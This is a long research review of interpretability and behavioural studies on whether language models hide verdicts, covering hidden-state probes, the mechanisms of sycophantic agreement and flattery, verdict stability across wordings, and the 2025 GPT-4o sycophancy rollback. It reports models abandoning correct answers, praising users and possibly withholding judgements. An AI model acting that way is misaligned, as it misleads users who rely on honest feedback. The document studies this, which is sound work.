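If Llama's hidden states predict Gemma's mistakes as well as Gemma's own do, the probe may have found a property of the questions instead of something private to Gemma. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They saved each model's hidden state after it processed a question but before it answered, then trained probes on these states to predict which questions each model would get right.

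On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states generally predicted its mistakes no better than the best other model's hidden states did. Gemma's hidden states predicted its own mistakes slightly better on factual questions, but they were also often the best at predicting other models' mistakes, so they may just contain a better description of the questions.

This comparison has a flaw, because the models usually succeed and fail together. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that detected only whether Llama would succeed would therefore predict fairly well whether Gemma would, even if each model had private information about its own success. So Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

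On these questions, each model's own hidden states gave better predictions for facts, but not for mathematics. The advantage for facts was about 5%, measured as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

(AUC from own states − AUC from the other model's states) / (1 − AUC from the other model's states).

In one comparison on trivia, the AUC for Gemma's own states was 0.034 higher than for the best alternative, which was 6.8% of the possible improvement. These figures imply an AUC of roughly 0.53 for Gemma's own states and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the alternative. Across the three models and three sets of factual questions, the advantage in that comparison ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers, and reached 0.081 at the best layer.

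Even this small advantage may be partly an effect of the test. Whenever Llama is right on these questions, Gemma is wrong, so any information in Llama's states about its own success makes the probe on Llama worse at predicting Gemma's. However, the advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, as we would expect if it came from the model recalling facts. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on two of the three sets of factual questions.

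The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because each model has stored a different selection of facts, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is mostly visible in the problem itself. A café plan is probably somewhere in between, since it states the rent, but judging it also requires the model to already know what usually makes cafés fail.

A signal that two models share could still be a judgement. Both might judge the rent too high and still praise the plan. *Masked by Consensus* tests whether a model has private information about its own success. But the café owner's suspicion would be correct if the chatbot reached a verdict and withheld it, even if any other model would have reached the same one.

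### Adding hidden states to everything else

A more direct approach is to build the best possible predictor without hidden states, and then add them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) did this for two cybersecurity tasks. The first required models to recall the codes of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an invented code. The second was a set of multiple-choice questions. The predictor without hidden states used the prompt, the content and form of the answer, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers.

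| Task and model | AUC without hidden states | AUC of hidden states alone | AUC of both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recalling codes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On the first task, the AUC of 0.944 was lower than the 0.989 from the visible information. But the task left little room for improvement, because the same invented code could appear in both the training and test data, and a classifier that used only the codes in Qwen's answers already scored 0.983.

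The multiple-choice results give more support for using hidden states, which alone did better than everything else combined for both models. But Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues took the full explanation into account, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen mostly returned just a letter, so its gain hardly changed. How much hidden states appear to add therefore depends partly on how thoroughly researchers have used the output.

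How much hidden states add also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares probes on hidden states with classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its words and topic. For Qwen3-1.7B on a new set of 784 questions, hidden states improved the accuracy of predicting which answers were correct by at most about 3 percentage points. On two established sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, they added 4 and 10 points for Qwen, but 25 and 21 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

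Size does not seem to explain this difference, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only about 6 points on PopQA. Llama's tendency to decline questions does not seem to explain it either, since most of its gain remained when the analysis excluded refusals. One possible cause is that Llama 3's post-training included examples that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. But the comparison left out the model's output probabilities, so some of Llama's gain may also be visible in them.

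In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two larger models whether programs the models had written were correct, a task closer to judging a café plan. The researchers wanted to predict when these YES or NO verdicts could be trusted. The obvious guide is the probability the model gives to its verdict.

They compared the verdict's probability with a probe on the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find that part, they ran the model on two programs, copied a portion of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run then gave the first run's verdict. They trained the selection of this portion until it usually did. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of the verdict's probability, and still 0.09 higher when the probe was trained on programs in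 a different programming language.

The gap between hidden states and output therefore does not always disappear in larger models. But the probe's advantage was inconsistent for the second model, gpt-oss-20b, and when Campos and colleagues moved the probe between two collections of programming tasks. The probe also predicted whether a verdict would be wrong, which does not show that the model had held back a better one. Similarly, if a person seems unsure while approving a plan, we may trust the approval less without concluding that they secretly reject it.

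### A large gain over a weak comparison

A weak comparison can make a hidden signal look large. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the differences between hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to score new answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on a school science test from 48% to 80%.

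The 48% figure came from choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, after adjusting for length. This is a weak way to use the model's output, because a correct answer in unusual words can have a low probability. Showing the model all the options and asking for a letter would let it compare them, and might narrow the gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the model had knowledge it could not express in its output.

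The direction did not help with answers that a model had written itself. Using it to choose among five such answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's usual answers. Always picking a correct answer when one was available would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attributed this to a difference in format between these answers and the ones used to find the direction.

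The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where a direction derived from that set added 38 to 52 percentage points. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) likewise reports that probes did far better than two output-based methods on questions designed to elicit misconceptions, though no better on ordinary ones. One method uses the probability the model gives to its answer being true, and the other measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. Both can fail when an error is common in the training text, because the model may repeat it as confidently and consistently as a fact.

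We would most expect hidden states to be useful on TruthfulQA, but the result there could also have a simpler cause. Armstrong and colleagues say their TruthfulQA direction separates well-calibrated answers from overconfident ones. If the correct answers tend to be more cautious, the direction may partly reflect their wording.

### What the remaining gap could mean

One could reply that the remaining gap is small but real. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, a probe correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 logic problems that the 4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly. The probe's average advantage over the margin was only 0.010, but the 95% interval (0.001 to 0.019) excluded zero.

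A small average gap can also hide a few serious cases. Suppose researchers test a chatbot on 500 good café plans and 500 bad ones. The margin ranks 495 of the bad plans below every good plan and the other five above every good plan, which gives it an AUC of 0.99. A probe that ranks all 1,000 plans correctly has an AUC of 1, so the gap is only 0.01, although the chatbot may have withheld its verdict on five plans. Tiny errors spread over hundreds of plans could produce the same gap. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to examine the individual plans on which the probe and the margin disagree.

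A second reply is that most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many of the tasks are artificial. Villuri and colleagues did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters or natural tasks with uncertain answers. More importantly, their logic and maze problems gave the model no reason to favour one answer, so the study measured information lost by accident. That may be a poor guide to what happens when a user plainly hopes for praise or insists on a mistaken claim.

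The margin also requires a question with two fixed answers, whereas the café owner asked for an opinion and received several paragraphs. Researchers could ask the model for YES or NO instead, but it might then form a verdict only because of the new question. To look for a verdict formed earlier, they would still need a probe on the model's hidden states as it reads the plan.

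## What happens inside when a model agrees with a user's error

Suppose a chatbot answers that 18 − 12 is 6 when the user offers no opinion. When a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks for the answer, it replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* to illustrate two kinds of sycophancy: agreement with a false claim, and flattery. If the model is suppressing its judgement to please the user, its hidden states should still encode "6" while it writes "5".

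### Giving way or not knowing

A model that accepts 18 − 12 = 5 may just be bad at subtraction. To rule this out, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, ask a model each question neutrally and then again with pressure, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They call it "true sycophancy" only if the model abandons a right answer. If the model's first answer was wrong and it changes that answer, they call it "uninformed deference".

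These are the results for exam questions, averaged over six languages and four kinds of pressure:

| Model | Right, then kept | Right, then changed | Wrong, then kept | Wrong, then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 32% | 8% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 28% | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61% | 19% | 6% | 14% |

Llama changed 74% of its answers, but more than half of the answers it changed had been wrong. Changing a wrong answer when someone objects isn't clearly a fault, so the overall rate exaggerates Llama's sycophancy. Higher accuracy did not reliably make a model less likely to abandon correct answers. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, Qwen got 70% right in English and then abandoned 64% of those answers. In Japanese it got 60% right and abandoned only 10% of those.

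One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows the answer, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) swapped the letters and the texts of the options, and kept a question only if the model still chose the right answer after every swap.

A user's claim can affect two questions equally but change the model's answer to only one of them, if the model was more confident about the other. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 5 on one question and 0.5 on another, and the user's claim reduces both margins by 2. The model then agrees with the user only on the second question.

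### Where the preferred answer switches

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Before each question, they inserted a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models agreed with the wrong option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway.

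To see when the preference changed, Wang and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B into logits for the four answer letters, then rescaled them so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. In the first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead. Between about layers 16 and 19 of 32, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it did.

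They then used activation patching, which swaps hidden states between prompts, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto, to test whether the later hidden states caused the agreement. Giving Llama the state from the neutral version of a question reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap induced agreement on neutral questions. But they made the swap at layer 32, where the hidden state is already close to a finished answer, so the test shows little about how the user's opinion produced the change.

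Chen and colleagues traced the process further back in the same model by patching one layer at a time at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For comparison, they also used questions without an opinion, in which they had moved the right answer to a different letter. On these questions, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, so the model apparently retrieves its answer there. When the prompt contained an opinion, patching began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the answer does, and influences which answer the model retrieves.

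A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carries the user's opinion. Switching off a few of them removed most of Llama's agreement but barely reduced its accuracy on neutral questions. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads were doing more than copying an answer letter. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process, in which persuasive text makes certain heads attend to the suggested option instead of the right one and copy it into the answer.

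The studies disagree about whether the user's expertise matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models agreed almost equally often with users who introduced themselves as beginners and those who introduced themselves as experts, and the rates differed by at most 4.4% in any model. But in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found that Llama's accuracy on medical exam questions fell to 15% when a hint attributed the wrong answer to a board-certified physician. Attributing the same answer to a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

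Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question, while Wang and colleagues put the opinion before it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim to the end of the prompt increased deference in all five models tested, but by at most 9.9 percentage points. Position may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

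### Agreement, praise and other routes

The reply "You are brilliant, the answer is 5" contains both agreement and praise, and a single tendency to please could produce both. To test whether it does, Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated mean-difference directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally.

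In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Adding the direction for agreeing with false claims to the hidden states made the model accept more of them, but hardly changed how often it accepted true claims or praised the user. Adding the praise direction increased praise and left agreement almost unchanged. Results were similar in two smaller models.

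Without steering, the model almost never accepted a false claim in these tests, so the examples of false agreement were presumably replies that the researchers had constructed. The model's hidden states differed between these replies and true agreements, but that may be because it was processing a false equation, much as a truth probe separates false statements from true ones. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the model recognises 5 as wrong while agreeing with it, or show what happens when a model produces such an agreement itself.

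Agreement may have several internal causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) put a Gemma 2 model in 948 social situations and prompted it to be accommodating out of warmth, a desire for approval, or fear of conflict. The replies were so similar that a text classifier identified the motive only 57.8% of the time, while probes of the model's activations identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards. However, the probes could have been detecting the different prompts. When Jain and colleagues removed the prompts and let the situations create the pressure, a probe still reached 96.7% accuracy, though it may then have been detecting the type of situation.

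The three states were most distinct at layer 18, but removing them had its largest effects at layers 22 to 26. Even there, the effects were small, so the states had little influence on the replies, although they could be decoded.

### Evidence that the right answer is overridden

The model's answer of 5 has two possible explanations. The model may work out 6 and keep that answer in its hidden states while something else overrides it. Or the user's claim may redirect the computation, so that the model arrives at 5 and has no conflicting judgement left when it answers. Only the first explanation is consistent with the model holding something back.

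*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the strongest case for an override. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that responded most to false statements also responded most to users' false claims. When Pandey switched off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model's agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, showing that the heads affected its behaviour. Its accuracy at judging facts stayed about the same (69% before and 70% after).

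But the rise from 28% to 81% comes from cases in which Gemma had been resisting the user, so it shows that the heads help the model disagree. In the 28% of cases where Gemma had already agreed with the user, the same signal may have been present but outweighed, or it may have been weak or missing.

Pandey also compared two versions of Llama 70B that differ only in their post-training. The newer one agreed with false claims 3.5% of the time and the older one 39%, but most of the shared heads were the same in both. Post-training seems to have changed how much the signal influenced the answer more than whether it existed.

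*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a model's written reasoning stayed correct under pressure but its final answer was wrong. In 84% of these cases, the letter of the correct answer was still the most probable immediately after the reasoning. The cases were selected because the reasoning was correct, so they don't show how often this happens.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B trivia questions, then told it that it was wrong and suggested a false answer. After each reply, Tran measured the probability the model assigned to its latest answer being true. When the model dropped a right answer for a wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. If the user had convinced the model, it should have rated the new answer as true, so the drop suggests that it was not convinced. But the model may have judged the new answer false only when asked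 for the rating.

Doubt alone may also cause a model to override the right answer internally. When a user asked only "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of attention heads affected the answer. Several of them encoded the original right answer, apparently to suppress it. But the model had already written that answer in the conversation, so the heads could have been drawing it from the transcript.

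### Evidence that the user's claim redirects the computation

The layer-by-layer results for stated opinions fit redirection better. The model seems to retrieve the user's answer instead of retrieving the right one and then discarding it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer when the prompt contained an opinion. Their method only detects information already in the form of an output, so it could miss a verdict in another form. Chen and colleagues' patching experiments do not have this limitation, and they also suggest that the opinion acts before the model retrieves an answer.

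Joswin and colleagues go further and claim that the hint erases the right answer. They trained probes to read the correct letter from hidden states on questions without hints, then applied them to questions with hints. On questions where Gemma 2 9B adopted the physician's answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

An accuracy so far below chance suggests that the probes were detecting the hinted letter. As in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the probes could have learned to detect either the right letter or the letter the model was about to give, because the two were the same in the training questions. To test for erasure, researchers would need to train probes both on questions where the model followed the hint and on questions where it didn't, always using the right letter as the label.

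The hint came after the question and its options, so it could not change the hidden states at those tokens. Any assessment the model had made while reading the question and options was still available when it answered. At most, the hint kept that assessment from reaching the last token.

Tran's experiment shows a similar problem with probes during a conversation. Tran trained a probe to predict whether Qwen's first answers were right, then left it unchanged. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose by 0.32 on average, even on questions it had not been trained on. The probe seemed to track whether the model was keeping its answer. The same happened with Llama 3 8B but not consistently with four other models.

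A model might also change its answer because it treats the user's claim as evidence. In Tran's experiment, the suggested answer mattered more than the user's disapproval. Qwen first answered 119 trivia questions correctly. It changed 77 of those answers when the user only stated a wrong answer, 30 when the user also said Qwen was mistaken, and 5 when the user asked again without suggesting an answer.

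Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a reliable source than when the user stated it as a belief. The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If the models had been hiding the right answer to please the user, they should have given it to the grader. Instead, the user's claim affected their answers about equally in both cases.

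This is some of the best evidence against deliberate concealment, though the test may have weakened any motive to conceal. In both cases the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, so the models had little reason to please the user even when the user was watching.

Shapira and colleagues also took two smaller models and, in each, set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' mistakes. This reduced sycophancy, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct information from experts, reference works and tools. Agreeing with the user therefore seems to rely partly on the same weights as accepting new information.

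In models that reason at length, the user's claim can redirect the reasoning too. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, asked five such models questions about images and then pressured them to accept wrong answers. The pressure often changed both the written reasoning and the answer. On a set of mathematics problems, when the researchers restored the reasoning a model had produced without pressure, it returned to 79.2% of the correct answers it had abandoned. This suggests that the altered reasoning led to the wrong answers, although the restored reasoning also nearly gave the model the solution.

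Both explanations probably apply in some cases. Redirection fits best when a user states a wrong answer and the model replies immediately. An override fits better when a model reasons correctly and then gives the wrong answer, and perhaps when the user expresses doubt without suggesting an alternative.

### Why a business plan is different

When a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", the attention heads that carry the stated opinion can direct the model towards that wrong answer. A user who pastes in a plan and asks for an opinion, as the café owner did, supplies a topic and perhaps a hint of the answer they hope for, but no specific wrong answer for the model to adopt. Chen and colleagues studied only single, explicit opinions about factual questions, and leave open whether the same heads carry a user's preferences in open-ended conversation.

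The evidence that does go beyond factual errors suggests different mechanisms. Pandey also studied agreement on contested opinions, where no answer is correct. The model used many of the same heads, but those heads wrote in a direction almost unrelated to the one for factual errors, and switching them off had small and inconsistent effects. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that agreement with factual errors shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise was separate from agreement, but the praise in their experiments consisted of compliments to the user, such as "You are fantastic", rather than favourable verdicts on the user's work.

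A neutral question can show that a model is able to answer correctly, but only if the question has a known answer. If a model answers 6 when asked neutrally, researchers can check that 6 is right and treat a later 5 as a departure from something the model could do. If the model calls a café plan promising in reply to a neutral question, they have no answer key to show whether that is a sound judgement, a mistake or a habit of politeness. Before treating a later change of verdict as a departure, they would have to establish that the model gives the same plan a similar verdict each time they ask.

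## Whether a model has a stable verdict on an idea

There is no answer key for the café plan, so researchers have to judge the chatbot's replies by their consistency. If the chatbot rates the plan as weak and praises it only to please the owner, the low rating should appear when there is nobody to please. For example, the owner could present the plan as a stranger's, ask the chatbot to compare it with a rival plan, or ask whether a bank should lend the money.

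A test for a stable verdict must include plans of different quality and check whether their ranking stays the same. Consistency alone is not enough, because a chatbot that praises every plan is also consistent.

### Three reasons for a changing score

Suppose three chatbots rate a strong café plan and a weak one from 1 to 10. Each chatbot rates each plan 25 times under each wording, always in a fresh conversation. These are the invented average ratings:

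| Request | A, strong plan | A, weak plan | B, strong plan | B, weak plan | C, strong plan | C, weak plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you think of my plan?" | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "What do you think of this stranger's plan?" | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| "Give me brutal honesty about my plan" | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Chatbot A rates the strong plan two points higher on average under every wording, so it has a stable verdict on which plan is better. Its individual ratings could still vary a lot. If they had a standard deviation of 1.5 and each plan were rated once, the weak plan would score higher about one time in six. But an average of 25 ratings would have a standard error of 1.5 / √25 = 0.3, so chance is unlikely to explain a two-point lead.

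Chatbot B has the same overall averages as A, but it prefers the weak plan under the first wording and the strong plan under the other two. It may be answering different questions, such as how appealing the café sounds under the first wording and how likely it is to make money under the others. Researchers could ask about appeal and profit separately. If those ratings stayed the same under all three wordings, B would have two stable verdicts, and the wording would determine which one it gave.

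Chatbot C gives both plans the same rating, and that rating changes only when the wording does. Its ratings don't reflect a verdict on these plans, although a probe might still find one in its hidden states.

With chatbot A, the request for brutal honesty lowers the weak plan's score from 7 to 3 and the strong plan's from 9 to 5. Both plans lose four points, so the request gives no new information about which is better. The owner of the weak plan would see only the 7 and the 3, and might conclude that 3 was the chatbot's real opinion. Such a request could easily lower both scores, because it implies that the plan has faults and because harsh reviews presumably follow similar requests in the training text.

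Averaging over wordings can recover a ranking, but the level of the ratings depends on which wordings the researchers include. Another harsh wording would lower the weak plan's average of 5, so that average is not its true rating either. To set the level, the researchers would need an outside standard. For example, they could ask the model for the probability that a café will still be open in two years, and check its answers against what happens to many cafés.

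### Feedback that follows the user's wishes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on 300 arguments, 400 poems and solutions to mathematics problems. They then repeated each request, adding only a sentence such as "I really like the argument", "I really dislike the argument" or "I wrote the argument". GPT-4 judged whether the new comment was more positive than the original.

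To take an invented example, if the comments became more positive in 80% of cases when the user liked a text and in 20% when the user disliked it, the difference would be 60 percentage points. In the real tests, the assistants' comments tended to be more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and less positive when the user disliked it.

In one example, Claude 2 commented on an explanation of why the sun looks white from space. It confirmed the premise that sunlight contains all the visible colours when the user liked the argument, but called the premise flawed when the user disliked it. The premise is correct, so the critical reply was wrong. A user who saw the praise and then the criticism might well have taken the criticism for the honest answer.

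This measure of positivity counts a slightly warmer comment the same as a much warmer one. It also does not show whether good arguments still got better comments than bad ones, so the assistants could have resembled any of the three invented chatbots.

A chatbot can use a warmer tone without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less faithful to the evidence. Under this rule, a chatbot may choose gentler words for a nervous café owner, but it may not leave out its concern about the rent. It may also change its verdict if the owner reports that the landlord has halved the rent, because that is new evidence about the plan, whereas the fact that the owner wrote the plan is not.

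Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to the preferences used in training. They analysed 15,000 comparisons between replies and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature made more than about a 6% difference to the probability that people preferred a reply.

In April 2025 a change in training made ChatGPT's flattery obvious to the public. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model had become too eager to please. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this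 probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Rewarding a model for replies that users like can produce praise without any private opinion behind it, although "disingenuous" suggests a speaker who privately thinks otherwise. OpenAI also reported that the new instructions reduced much of the harm before it restored the old version. If a few lines of instructions can lower the level of praise overnight, that level is poor evidence of how a model judges any particular plan.

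### What a stricter request brings out

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a request for brutal honesty. It used 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with the results removed. It labelled 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound, based on the soundness scores that reviewers gave the papers. Twelve models assessed each proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, while the strict one told the model to default to "low soundness" unless the idea and the design were clearly strong.

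These are the shares of proposals that the models approved:

| Model | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

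On average, the strict prompt made the models much harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The gap between their approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 17.8 percentage points under the standard prompt and 16.3 under the strict one.

Individual models behaved very differently. Kimi-Linear resembled chatbot C, because it approved unsound proposals slightly more often than sound ones under both prompts. Llama seemed just as indiscriminate under the standard prompt, but under the strict prompt there was a gap of about 15 points between its approval rates for sound and unsound proposals. Similarly, the small model that answered YES to every logic problem still had margins that separated most valid conclusions from invalid ones.

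Claude Opus 4.6's results best support the café owner's suspicion. It distinguished the two groups under the standard prompt, and did so more clearly under the strict one. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap of the 12 models under the standard prompt, but it rejected every proposal under the strict one, so a harsh verdict from it under that prompt is no evidence that a proposal is bad.

The models were probably not lenient out of politeness, because their task was to classify proposals, not to reply to the people who wrote them. Preference training does not seem to explain all of the leniency either, since a Qwen 3.5 model behaved similarly before and after instruction tuning. The models may miss many of the flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments plainly did not fit the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It did assess the content, but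 it was less sensitive to subtler flaws. Similarly, a chatbot might notice that a café plan includes no customers but overlook that rent would take up 40% of revenue.

The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so their scores may reflect information that the models lacked. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, with one researcher for each proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound and 91.1% of those they judged sound. The strict prompt reduced these figures to 15.0% and 32.5%. This pattern was similar to the one based on the reviewers' scores.

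The café owner's request, "give me brutal honesty", probably pushes the verdict in the same direction as the strict prompt, but its effect may be weaker because, unlike that prompt, it doesn't name a default verdict.

### Asking for the same opinion in another form

A harsh request can lower a model's rating of every plan, but a change of format should not reverse its preference between two plans. Suppose a chatbot rates the café plan 7 and a bookshop plan 6, then picks the bookshop when asked which is better. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) study this type of conflict in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*. They call a model consistent if it accepts its own answer when asked to check it. In their example, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but answered "False" when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false. GPT-4 was consistent 76%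 of the time.

This check needs no answer key, so researchers can use it on business plans. But a model that answers inconsistently may still have a verdict, because a general tendency to say "yes" or "false" could also cause the inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder used a broader version of the check, asking 16 questions about each case. The most capable models did well, but the test did not include a user hoping for praise.

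In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. If it could, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

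Khan and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which examines surveys of models' cultural values. According to a summary in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), the results changed with the format of the questions, a model's match with a culture on one dimension did not predict its match on others, and telling a model to adopt a cultural perspective had erratic effects.

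These two findings can both be right. A chatbot could rank a hundred business plans without contradicting itself under one wording, and produce a different but equally consistent ranking under another. Coherent choices in one format would then be evidence of a verdict only in that format. To establish a more general verdict, researchers would have to compare the rankings across formats.

Nogueira and colleagues tested how stable assistants' opinions are over a conversation. They used 38 claims, including that vaccines are safe and that Brazil should create a wealth tax. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was undecided, and talked to each of 13 assistants in Portuguese for five turns. In half of the conversations, the user repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion. In the other half, users who agreed or disagreed argued for their side and undecided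 users explored both, without ever asking for the assistant's opinion.

Another model then judged the position the assistant had reached by its last reply. The assistant counted as mirroring on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the user who supported the claim and the one who opposed it. The median assistant mirrored its users on 50.0% of topics when they asked for an opinion and on 78.9% when they argued. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 34.2% to 94.7%, Kimi K2's fell from 31.6% to 23.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed below 8% in both cases.

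Some of the variation was noise. When Nogueira and colleagues repeated 148 conversations with the same settings, they got the same verdict in 117 of them, or 79%. Mirroring depends on two verdicts, so if changes are independent, both would stay the same only about 62% of the time (0.79 × 0.79). But random changes would not favour the user's side, so if noise were the main cause, assistants should have opposed both users about as often as they agreed with both. Apart from Haiku, they rarely opposed both.

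The assistants may also have had opinions that the arguments changed. To test this, the researchers took 200 cases in which an assistant had sided for or against a claim when talking to the undecided user, then had three models play a user who argued the opposite side. Claude Opus 4.6 reversed the assistant's position in 71.0% of these cases, and the weakest of the three did so in 58.6%. When the assistant had started neutral, the same two models persuaded it in 83.6% and 77.3% of conversations.

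Models therefore seem somewhat harder to persuade when they already hold a position, especially with weaker arguments. But the comparison is not quite fair, because moving from neutral to one side is a smaller change than switching sides, and the topics also differed.

An assistant can reasonably change its answer in response to a good argument. But if it ends up agreeing with whoever is arguing, its final answer mostly depends on which user it is talking to. For example, a chatbot may agree with a café owner who spends five turns defending a plan, even though it would have agreed with a sceptical business partner who argued against it.

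### Comparing models' verdicts with those of experts

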